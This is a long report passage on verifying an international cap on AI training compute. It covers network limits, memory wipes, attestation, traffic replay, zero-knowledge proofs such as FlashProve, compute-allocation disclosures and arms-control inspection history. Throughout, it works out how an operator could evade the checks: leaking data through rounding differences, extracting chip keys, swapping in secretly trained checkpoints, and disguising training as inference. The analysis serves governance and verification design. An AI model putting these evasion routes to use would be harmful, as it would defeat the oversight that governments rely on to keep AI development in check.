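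All of this is extrapolation. The Covenant run combined about 20 copies of a model far smaller than the leading ones, whereas a frontier data centre would have to combine thousands. Averaging that many copies might work much less well, which would make the slowdown worse than tenfold. Nobody trained the same 72-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the method reduced the model's quality even at that scale. But the slowdown could also shrink, because a treaty would give developers a reason to look for methods that work at 10 megabytes a second, and they have had little reason to do so until now.

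The stricter limit also hampers some services, since it leaves room for text but not for generating video. AI agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen could be affected too, because they take in many images. A treaty could license faster connections for such services, but inspectors would then have to watch those connections more closely.

Network limits also can't stop a training run that fits inside one group of chips. A group of 128 H100s reaches the MIRI threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in three to seven and a half months without sending any data outside the group. Slow cables between groups therefore protect only against violations quicker than that.

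### Wiping the memory

A group that trains alone has to store the half-trained model somewhere. If the owner must regularly erase all of the group's memory and reload only approved models, the hidden model is lost.

The owner carries out the erasure, so the verifier needs proof of it. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes tests of one such proof. The verifier sends a random number, and the machine uses it to calculate more numbers, each depending on earlier ones, until they fill the memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers stored at random places and allows about a millisecond for each reply. If the owner has secretly kept a file in some of that space, the numbers that should be there are missing, and the machine has to recalculate them within that limit.

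The test is secure only if the machine can't recover a missing number within a millisecond. The processor in the test could do 40,900 basic calculations in that time, so Amodo's engineers arranged the numbers to make recovering a missing one take at least 65,536. The numbers also have to fill every part of the machine at the same moment. Otherwise the owner could keep a file by moving it to a second disk while wiping the first, and then moving it back.

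The engineers first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and erased more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory. They estimate from speeds measured on a server with H200 chips that a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes, not counting the disks. Disks are much slower. A one-terabyte disk advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill. A GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk could take more than 24 hours. Amodo is considering writing to several disks at once and keeping the disks outside the trays.

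Without disks, a 43-minute wipe would take up 3% of the chips' working time if done once a day and 72% if done once an hour.

Wipes and network limits are each rather weak alone but much stronger together. How often wipes are needed depends on the network, because between two wipes an owner can move out at most the permitted speed multiplied by the time. At 10 megabytes a second, an owner could move 864 gigabytes out of a rack in a day, which is most of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per weight. The owner could bring it back after the wipe and continue training, though with long interruptions. At 100 kilobytes a second, only 8.6 gigabytes could leave in a day, so daily wipes would destroy nearly everything a large hidden model had learned, though a small model could still get out in time.

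### When most of the training is inference

Every method so far relies on training being different from inference, but reinforcement learning is mostly inference. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is the same work a chip does when the model responds to a customer.

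*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a developer who generates the attempts on monitored chips and calculates the weight updates at a hidden site with about 5% of the computing power. The hidden site needs so little because the developer can discard most attempts, which teach the model very little. The paper concludes that existing prototypes of these checks would hardly slow such training. Kimpson's experiments didn't include reinforcement learning, but a probe on the monitored chips would probably record something close to ordinary answering, because the weight updates would happen at the hidden site.

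This also makes hidden chips more dangerous than a simple count suggests. On their own, 80 H100s need a year to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If they do only the updates, and updates are 5% of the work, they can draw on another 1,520 monitored chips, and the combined run passes 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 days. (That assumes the monitored chips work as efficiently as they would in ordinary training. Generating text usually leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused, so the real time would be longer.)

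The developer still has to get the newest weights into the monitored chips and the useful attempts out, and a verifier could try to block either flow. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes three stricter checks and predicts that any one of them would hinder training with current algorithms, probably for at least a year. The verifier could account for more than 95% of the monitored computing, leaving little spare capacity for secret attempts. It could require wipes every few minutes, before new weights finish loading. Or it could replay recorded traffic so exactly that less than 0.01% of the output could be something other than the declared model's answers.

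A wipe takes 43 minutes, so the second of these isn't feasible for now. The author originally called it an open question whether any of them could be ready at short notice, but later became more hopeful about the other two. The estimate of a year assumes that humans are doing the research. If AI systems are already inventing new training methods quickly, the author sees no fundamental reason why such restrictions must keep working.

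A treaty has to define which computation counts as training, and better sensors won't settle that. If only weight updates count, a reinforcement-learning run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that uses 5% of its compute for updates would be recorded as 10²⁴ FLOP. If the model's practice attempts count too, inspectors have to know what each answer is for, because a practice attempt can be the same computation as a reply to a customer. A company can also save ordinary replies and train on them later. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals such as a model's training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, give too little information to prevent covert development. If an agreement allowed only inference on declared chips, inspectors wouldn't have to measure the size of each training run, but they would still have to find out whether the answers were used for training.

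## Proving what code ran by attestation, recomputation and cryptographic proof

An inspector who measures power or slows down cables has to guess what the chips are computing. A data centre's operator could instead prove what they are computing. In attestation, the chip signs a statement identifying the software it is running. In recomputation, or replay, someone reruns a sample of the recorded work and compares the results. The operator could also supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a program produced a result and reveals nothing else.

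All of these methods use hashes, which are short fingerprints of files, usually 32 bytes long. Changing one bit of a file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash. An operator who hands over the hash of a model's weights has therefore committed to those weights without revealing them.

| Method | Operator commits to | Verifier sees | Verifier must trust | Main cost | What stays hidden |
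|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Software and model | A signed hash | The chip's maker, and that nobody has broken into the chip | Insecure chips may need replacing | Code, weights, users' data |
| Replay on the verifier's machines | All network traffic | Hashes, and a verdict on a sample | Its own machines, and that no traffic bypasses the recorders | About 1% of the chips, perhaps 5% of their speed | Everything, if the machines don't leak |
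| Replay on the operator's machines | All network traffic | Hashes, sizes and running times | That its limits on size and time are tight enough | About the same | Everything, including the program |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The model's weights | A proof for each sampled answer | The mathematics and the checking software | 72 to 94 times the computing behind each answer proved | The weights |

All of them apply only to chips that the verifier knows about.

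### Attestation

Attestation uses the same kind of secret key as the location checks, and the chip's manufacturer vouches for the key. When the machine starts, a small program fixed in the hardware hashes the software before loading it. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs the number and the hash together. A valid signature means that a chip with that key loaded that software, and the random number ensures that the signature isn't a copy of an old one. The verifier learns only the hash, so it needs another way to know what the software does.

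Modern server processors and some AI chips already offer attestation as part of confidential computing, which also encrypts the data they are working on. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting held by the research groups FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, attestation can show that a machine has loaded the expected model and that nobody has tampered with the code. Current versions don't suit the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

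A chip could sign more than a hash. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes certificates for the amount of computation in a training run, the kind of work a chip is doing, and details such as whether a dataset contains high-risk material. Enforcing a training threshold depends most on the first of these. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes pairing each AI chip with a separate "guarantee processor" that would issue receipts for what data went in and how the chip processed it. The devices would combine the receipts into a summary, so a verifier might learn a model's total training compute without seeing its design.

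Attestation shifts the verifier's trust from the operator to the chip's maker. If American data centres used Nvidia's keys to prove their compliance, China would wonder whether the US government had copies of the keys and could sign false reports. The operator could also take a chip to a laboratory and extract its key, because confidential computing gives little protection against skilled physical attacks. With that one key, the operator could sign false statements about what a machine is doing.

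Inspecting the chips would not prove that they have no backdoors. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

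Baker and colleagues still include on-chip features among their six layers of verification, because nothing else gives such a detailed view of what a chip is doing. A government that trusts the chip's maker could use these features to check domestic companies, but between rival states, attestation is at best extra evidence.

### Recording the traffic and replaying a sample

Replay avoids relying on the AI chips' own reports. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed monitoring hardware to verify compliance with rules on training. Cankaya's newer design starts with network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. A tap on every link between a group of AI servers and the outside world hashes all the traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the operator keeps the traffic.

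Later the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to bring the corresponding records into a sealed auditing room at the data centre, where machines check them against the hashes. The machines then run the declared model on each recorded question and compare the result with the recorded answer. Only the verdict leaves the room. If a record is missing or doesn't match its hash, the operator fails the audit. If the answers differ, either the operator's declaration was false or there was a technical fault.

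The verifier's taps sit on cables that carry the operator's secrets, so the operator needs protection too. An optical splitter, made by fusing strands of glass, gives the operator a copy of everything a tap sends. The operator recalculates the hashes to check that the tap sent nothing else, then forwards them with its own equipment at random times to erase any message hidden in the timing. A second splitter lets the verifier check that the operator forwarded them correctly. Both sides have to trust the splitters, which they can examine under a microscope, but neither has to trust the other's chips.

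*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the hashing method. Ulyssean and Amodo have physical prototypes of network taps, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*.

Replaying everything would take a second data centre, but a small sample is enough. If a share f of the tasks is false and the verifier replays n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false task is

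P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 95%. For any small f, the verifier needs roughly 3 ÷ f samples to reach 95%, so it needs about 30,000 if a cheater falsifies 0.01% of the answers. For a given f, the required number of samples is the same whether the site handles a million tasks or a billion. But 0.1% of a billion is a million false tasks, so the verifier needs to detect a smaller f at a large site, which takes more samples.

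The verifier can instead check a fixed share of tasks. Suppose replay machines make up 1% of the site's computing and run a tenth as efficiently as the originals, because they have to imitate another company's chips. They can then check one task in 1,000. An operator who falsifies 1,000 tasks should expect to be caught once, and one who falsifies 3,000 has a 95% chance of being caught. If each false answer hides 2 kilobytes, 3,000 of them can carry 6 megabytes out of the site. The compressed update for a trillion-parameter model in the earlier bandwidth example was 27 gigabytes, about 4,500 times as much.

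Cankaya relies on deterrence here. Cheating doesn't pay if

P × L > G

where L is what the cheater loses if caught and G is what it hopes to gain. At P = 95%, L has to be only slightly larger than G. But a government that thinks secret superintelligence would settle its rivalry for good may not believe that any penalty is that large. The verifier also has to replay its samples quickly, since a big site can pass a low threshold within hours.

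Hardware faults can also cause mismatches. If one honest replay in 10,000 fails because of a fault, a sample of 3,000 has a 26% chance of containing at least one failure when nobody is cheating. With f = 0.1%, the sample would contain three false answers on average. One mismatch is therefore weak evidence of cheating, but several are hard to explain as accidents. Cankaya wants the parties to measure the normal error rate beforehand and agree on how to investigate each mismatch.

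### Getting the same answer twice

A computer rounds after every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 258. Chips usually add in higher precision, which makes these differences smaller but doesn't eliminate them. The order can depend on how busy the server is and which other customers' requests it is processing at the same time. In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny difference can also send a piece of text to a different part of the network.

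The verifier could tolerate small differences, but the operator could then hide messages in them. When the verifier uses simplified whole-number arithmetic instead of the chip's own, an operator can typically hide about 0.3 bits in each token. A rack producing 6,000 tokens a second could leak 19 megabytes a day that way, and 1,000 racks could leak 19 gigabytes.

A computation can be repeated exactly if the software fixes the order of operations. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reports that this reduces speed by about 5%, and DeepSeek reports a minimal loss. Other companies' systems might slow down more. Repeating the work on different chips is harder, though Cankaya points to a system called Verde that gets identical results from several models of Nvidia chip. A state that insists on replaying the work on chips it made itself would need identical results across chips from different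 manufacturers.

### Whose machines do the replay

If the verifier supplies the replay machines, it can be sure which program they run and can have its software read the code, but the operator has to worry that the machines will send its secrets to the verifier. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". Shielding might cut the leakage to around a kilobit a second. At that rate, stealing a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per weight, would take about 250 years. But a description of a new training method might take up only 10 kilobytes, which would leak in 80 seconds.

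Cankaya would have each party bring its own machines and let nothing out until the machines agree on a verdict. A machine could still leak one bit by deliberately disagreeing, so the parties would limit how many faults each may have.

The operator could also run the replay on its own machines. Nothing would leak, but the verifier would see only hashes and could not tell which program had run. It could still measure how much data entered, how much came out and how long the machines ran. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) bases a test on limits on these three quantities. It calls a workload compartmentalised if it splits into separate tasks, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computing. Every task must start from the same frozen copy of the model and code and use nothing left over from other tasks.

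Answering questions fits within these limits, since a request of a million tokens needs about 2 megabytes of input. Training on a trillion tokens takes a million times as much data. Splitting the training run into small tasks doesn't get around the limits, because each task needs the results of the one before. Those results include the model's weights and the running averages that the training procedure keeps for them. For a model the size of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, they total 10 to 20 terabytes, or five to ten million times the permitted input. If the parties capped each task at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to pass that much data along a million times.

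Reuter and colleagues argue that no frontier training run could pass their test, even with an algorithm designed to beat it. The margin is very large for ordinary pretraining but may be much smaller for reinforcement learning, because some methods change a model by adding a correction to its weights that can be as small as a few megabytes. A developer could try to hide a correction in each task and use the monitored chips to generate practice answers. Companies also have to replace the frozen copy when they release a new model, and each replacement could contain the results of hidden training.

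### Zero-knowledge proofs and FlashProve

Checking a calculation can take much less computation than doing it. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. To check that A × B = C, a verifier can choose a random column of numbers r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes 2 × 10¹² operations and this check takes about 6 × 10⁸, about 3,300 times fewer. Zero-knowledge systems can use tests like this on numbers that the verifier never sees. The prover does most of the computation, because it has to connect every step of the calculation to the committed weights without revealing them.

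Cryptographic proofs used to be too slow to be practical. In February, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) still described them as thousands of times slower than plain inference in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*. In November, *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic researchers built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a public model from Meta with 400 billion parameters.

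The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. It can then prove that a particular answer came from those weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that one H100 proves about 110 tokens a second and that a proof for 1,024 tokens takes up 18.78 megabytes. Checking that proof takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Proving took about 72 times as much chip time as running the same model with vLLM, a common program for serving models, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Razzaq (2026) adds in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the chip proves 111 tokens a second when it handles requests in batches of 24, but only 17 when it handles them one at a time.

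Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes a description of the release as "intermediate progress". The verifier also has to trust the software. Some earlier zero-knowledge systems had bugs that let a prover prove false statements undetected. FlashProve's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that its protocol is sound, and wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean. But Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

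Nobody would prove every answer if that took 94 times as much computing as producing them. As with replay, however, the verifier can wait until the answers exist and then ask for proofs of a random sample. A data centre that sets aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs can then prove about one token in 94,000. Even if proofs took a million times as much computing as the answers, it could prove one token in a billion, which might seem enough to catch large-scale cheating.

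Long contexts weaken this argument. To prove a token near the end of a long conversation, the prover normally has to prove how the model processed everything before it. With 10,000 tokens of context, proving the sampled token takes about 10,000 times as much computation, so the same amount of computation covers one token in 10 trillion instead of one in a billion. A company producing 480 trillion tokens a month would then prove only 48 of them. That sample would reliably catch a cheater only if they falsified about 6% or more of the output.

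The operator could also commit to the intermediate results that a model stores for each token, which would let it prove a single step separately. A false step could then hide roughly 30 kilobytes, the size of those results plus the token. At one proof per billion steps, an operator could hide about 30 terabytes before it should expect to be caught, enough for 30 copies of a trillion-parameter model. At one proof per 94,000 steps, it could hide less than 3 gigabytes, so FlashProve's speed would make a big difference if it carried over to this approach.

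FlashProve proves a whole request at once, so every token in a sampled request counts. Its limit is 1,024 tokens per request, about 750 words, while an AI agent working on software may read hundreds of times as much. The start-up Attestable announced a system in August that handles 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The system uses whole-number arithmetic for now, which may allow the kind of leak described above, and the company calls its benchmarks alpha results.

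### Knowing what the program does

Even a perfect proof that a declared program ran does not show whether the program was training a model. Somebody has to classify the program, and a developer who wants to cheat can write training code that looks like something else.

No classifier can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it trains a model. Under Rice's theorem, published in 1953, no program can always decide correctly whether another program's results have a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. If somebody had a perfect training detector, they could use it to find out whether any program Q ever finishes. They would write a new program that runs Q and then, if Q finishes, trains a model, and they would run the detector on it. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out whether Q finishes for every Q.

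Despite the theorem, a verifier can still refuse programs it can't understand. The parties could draw up a list of approved programs, and operators would prove that everything they ran was on it. Inspectors would then review each program once instead of judging every computation. The list would have to include weights as well as code, because a program's behavior depends on the weights it loads. FlashProve suits this well, since a regulator could compare the provider's commitment with those of approved models. Razzaq reports that Anthropic lists this check among the intended uses, along with confirming that hardware is doing inference.

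An approved list would also hinder reinforcement learning split between monitored chips and a hidden site, because after the first update the updated model would not be on the list. It would not stop a company from saving an approved model's ordinary replies to train on later. It would also burden honest companies, which change their code often and would need approval for each change.

Another option is to allow only simple kinds of program. The rules could require the operator to write each one as a fixed diagram of mathematical operations, with no open-ended loops and a limited length. Software can trace every path through such a diagram and check, for example, that nothing in it updates the weights. Some harmless scientific programs would fail the check and need a licence. Reuter and colleagues' limits on input, output and computing are an alternative that doesn't require anyone to read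 the program.

Cankaya's design keeps the committed records so that the parties can re-examine them later with better software and, if they agree to it, human auditors. A cheater would therefore have to disguise its code well enough to evade future detectors. That should help deter cheating, but a detector written two years later would come too late to stop the training run.

### Verifying a training run

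A verifier can check each answer in inference separately because every answer starts from the same weights. To check a training run that the MIRI draft permits, the verifier has to check the run's history. The developer would commit to the code, the data in the order the model saw them, the starting weights and a series of checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The verifier would repeat some of the intervals between checkpoints and compare the results. If the record is true, adding up the operations in all the intervals gives the training compute. At 10 to 20 terabytes per checkpoint, 1,000 checkpoints of a very large model would fill 10 to 20 petabytes.

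Sampling works less well here, because one false interval can be enough for the developer to cheat. If a run has 10,000 intervals and the developer swaps in the weights of a better, secretly trained model at one of them, a verifier who repeats 3,000 intervals has only a 30% chance of finding the swap. Machines in the auditing room could also compare every pair of neighbouring checkpoints and look for a sudden jump in the weights, which takes far less computation than repeating the training. The developer could avoid a jump by spreading the change over many intervals, but then there would be more false intervals to find. Both sides would also have to help choose the random numbers that set the starting weights, because otherwise the developer could start the run from the secret model.

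Training data can also hide computing. A developer could train a large, forbidden model at an undeclared site, have it write billions of words, and train a small declared model on them. Every receipt for the declared run would be accurate but would omit most of the computing behind the result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes this as an open problem, and Baker and colleagues list tests for deceptive code and data among the remaining work.

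In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) want to prove facts about a training run, such as the compute it used, while keeping the model and data secret. They aim for an overhead of a few per cent, since nobody training a frontier model would accept double the cost. They estimate that a proof of concept will take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and list 13 open problems. The earlier systems they reviewed handled only inference or light fine-tuning, on models of at most about 13 billion parameters, and their proofs covered a stand-in for the arithmetic that chips actually do.

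Even if they succeed, a proof that a run used 5 × 10²³ FLOP would establish C but not A. An inspector would look in the code for a more efficient training method, but a developer with a valuable new method would want the proof to keep that code secret.

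## Data-centre inspections, audits and the protection of secrets

Finding out how efficient a training method is, or what a training run was for, eventually requires reading the code or questioning the people who wrote it. Inspectors at a declared site could do both, along with simpler tasks such as counting chips. But the inspections that reveal the most about software would also be the most useful to spies, and states have refused arms treaties before because they feared spying.

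### What inspectors can do at a declared site

| Inspectors' task | What they can establish | Hardware or software | What a rival might learn as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count chips and read serial numbers | How many chips of each type the site has | Hardware | How much computing the state could mobilise |
| Trace cables and check seals | Which chips can work together, and whether anyone has opened a rack | Hardware | Where the site's bottlenecks are |
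| Install cameras, power meters and traffic monitors | Whether chips leave, and how busy they are | Hardware, with hints about software | When big experiments run, and how often machines fail |
| Read job logs | Who used which chips, for how long and for what | Software, if the logs are true | The company's research plans |
| Read code and data | What a training run did | Software | The training methods themselves |
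| Interview staff | Whether people's accounts match the records | Both | Whatever the staff let slip |

Counting the chips is tedious but feasible. At 72 chips to a rack, a site with 100,000 chips has about 1,400 racks. If two inspectors need ten minutes to read a rack's serial numbers and check its seals, ten such pairs can finish in three working days. To catch dead chips, inspectors would also run a known calculation on a random sample. If the operator had replaced 1,000 working chips with dead ones, testing 300 chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one dead chip. If the operator had removed and replaced only 80 working chips, which could together perform a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, inspectors would have to test about 3,700 for the same chance.

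A data centre's scheduler, the program that assigns work to chips, logs every job. Inspectors can check whether the logged jobs and idle time account for all the hours the chips were available. In two weeks, 100,000 chips provide 33.6 million chip-hours. If the total is only 32 million, the missing 1.6 million are enough for two training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. But an operator who logs a training run as serving customers passes this check, because the hours still add up.

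Inspectors can also interview engineers separately about what the cluster was used for during a given period. Baker and colleagues favour this method because it is simple and has precedents, but interviews are less effective when the people hiding a violation are good at lying. Better lie detectors might help, though governments could easily abuse them.

### Compute allocation disclosures

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies use such logs to show that they have slowed down. Each company would regularly publish how it divides its compute, and an outside auditor would check the figures. The AI Futures Project, where the proposal originated, calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures. A company could then promise to use no more than, say, 15% of its compute to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), who also posted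 the proposal on the project's blog, roughly estimate that such a cap from January 2027 would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. They published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any single detail.

Every job would get a log entry recording its chip-hours, chip type, time and user. The rest of the entry would depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | What else the entry holds |
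|---|---|
| Research and development | Code and datasets, links to the jobs and AI agents it started, and a link to any agent that started it |
| Answering customers | Model, tokens, a transcript if the company may keep one, and whether the exchange feeds into training |
| Using models inside the company | The same, plus links to any research jobs the model launched |
| Monitoring | Model, tokens, a transcript if the company may keep the input, and links to the work it monitors |

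The links would also help to enforce a training threshold, since an auditor could use them to add up the jobs if someone had split a run into many small ones. The transcripts would not cover customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep their data, so a company could disguise its own research as work for such a customer.

The company would next convert its chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimate how much of its hardware was idle. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes training better models, testing new algorithms, preparing data, and any use of models that supports these activities. Safety research counts as capabilities work if it also makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define the boundary precisely, but they think its exact position matters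 little as long as nobody can use the work classified as "everything else" to advance capabilities much.

The scheme sorts jobs by purpose, so practice attempts in reinforcement learning count as capabilities work even though they look like answers to customers. But sensors can't detect a job's purpose, so an auditor has to read the code or the transcript, or ask someone.

In the proposal's example, a company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities work, with 64% going to research and 2% to customer traffic that the company trains on. After the company moves compute to other uses, the capabilities share falls to 20% and the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

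The company might publish these figures every two weeks, along with its methods, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects it classed as outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of that compute really went to capabilities research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project, but the chance would fall to 26% if the true figure were a hundredth. A reader would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description.

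Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides the auditor's job into checking that the visible compute went where the company says and checking that the company isn't using any other compute. He argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs both checks. To check Amodei's waiting period, for example, an auditor would have to make sure that no chip inside the company was running the restricted model, that nobody was doing the company's research through its public service and passing back the results, and that the company wasn't using a competitor's model instead.

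Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of their scheme couldn't verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would create strong pressure to cheat. The company writes the log and classifies the jobs, and under a cap, every job it reclassifies as something other than capabilities work frees compute for research. They worry most about companies using outside compute and misclassifying capabilities work. Both can happen without anyone deciding to lie. A manager short of compute may sincerely describe a borderline project as safety research, and a team may move its experiments to a partner's machines. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or staff could conspire without the executives knowing.

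They recommend that companies state that they aren't doing either of these things, and publish the statement where a false one has consequences. The statement could first appear in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later move to financial filings, since a chief executive who is liable for the figures has a good reason to check them.

With additional auditing measures, they argue, the error could stay at about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. This is an estimate, not the result of a trial. If it means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%. That is still less than a third of the 66% in the example, so the report would be good evidence of a slowdown. Enforcing a fixed threshold requires much more precision. At a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could perform 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the two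 weeks between reports, or 29 times the MIRI draft's ban level. A cap on the share of compute also allows larger runs whenever the company buys more chips.

As *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues, rival states would need evidence about individual workloads as well as totals. An auditor might get that evidence from an American company by reading its logs and code under a confidentiality agreement, but the US government would be much less willing to let a Chinese inspector read them.

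### Why states turn inspectors away

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms treaties are uncommon because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance also see things that would help their own side in a war. Fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain why these treaties are uncommon, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let inspectors go everywhere, and inspections cost little compared with an arms race or a war.

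In their model, one state is tempted to arm in secret and another monitors it. Leaving out a factor for how much states discount the future, the first state will comply only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the two states' combined saving from the treaty, which is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheater is after succeeding than after being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The term in brackets is the total chance that the cheating becomes known, since a state that succeeds will soon reveal its new power.

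Suppose S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. If λ is 10%, the monitor must detect at least 44% of unfinished efforts. If λ rises to 15% and nothing else changes, that minimum becomes 76%. Better training algorithms would probably raise λ under a compute treaty, because a secret run would need less time and fewer chips.

The level of access, τ, also has a ceiling. Above it, the inspectors' government learns so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the treaty, so the inspected state refuses to allow that much access. If deterring cheating requires more access than the ceiling, no treaty is possible. Without the ceiling, a treaty is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat.

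Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. Inspectors had to see Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were big enough to hide weapons work, but he lived there while the United States was encouraging coups against him. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he had reason to fear inspections. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had something to hide, and it contributed to the 2003 invasion.

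Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could count in the dockyards. They couldn't agree on limits for military aircraft. The same factories could build civilian planes, and Britain feared that the inspections needed to check them would reveal how unprepared it was. The chips in a data centre, like battleships, are fairly easy to count. But to find out whether they are training a forbidden model, a rival has to look inside a working business, as inspectors would have had to do with aircraft factories.

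### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union had this argument while negotiating the 1963 test-ban treaty. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to some of the suspicious sites. They had once asked for 20 visits a year. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace that number to the idea of checking a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 a year. By December 1962 the Americans were asking for eight to ten visits and the Soviets were offering two or three, according to Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). The Americans lowered their request to seven in February (Time, *world test ban chronology*), and the talks then stalled.

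Neither seven visits nor three would have come close to guaranteeing detection. If the Soviets had hidden five tests among 100 tremors and the inspectors had chosen sites at random, seven visits would have had a 31% chance of reaching at least one test, and three visits a 14% chance. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. The two governments were still arguing over how much risk to accept, which seismologists couldn't settle. The Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that even officials in Kennedy's administration disagreed about how many visits were necessary.

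They also disagreed about what to settle first. In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the Soviets wanted to fix the number of inspections before the procedures, whereas the West couldn't agree on a number until it knew what inspectors would be allowed to do (Department of State, 1963).

Soviet officials said the West wanted to send spies. Kennedy offered to accept reasonable security measures during the inspectors' journeys, as long as the inspectors could confirm that they had reached the right place. The Soviet suspicion had some basis. Burr and Montford write that the hope of opening up Soviet society had significantly influenced American policy on inspections under Eisenhower. Khrushchev later said in his memoirs that if inspectors had come, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The final treaty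 banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, and required no inspections.

Espionage probably wasn't the only obstacle. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing weapons however much inspectors could see, and conservative senators demanded a system that nobody could evade. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to show how opponents of a ban used real technical doubts. For example, a large enough underground cavity does muffle an explosion, and opponents assumed that an evader would manage to dig one and hide the other evidence, though this would have been difficult. Coe and Vaynman reply that such critics have influence mainly because states refuse the inspections that would satisfy them.

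### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Coe and Vaynman expect better sensors to help arms control, since a state that can see enough from outside doesn't need to ask for access. Spy satellites made this possible for missiles in fixed silos. Daley argues that in AI, better monitoring can also make an agreement less likely.

He imagines a treaty under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Even if inspectors received only summaries of chip use, a good analyst could work out how often a laboratory starts a big experiment. Records of outages would show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst who combined this with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers could learn more. The other side could also store the data and analyse it again years later with better AI.

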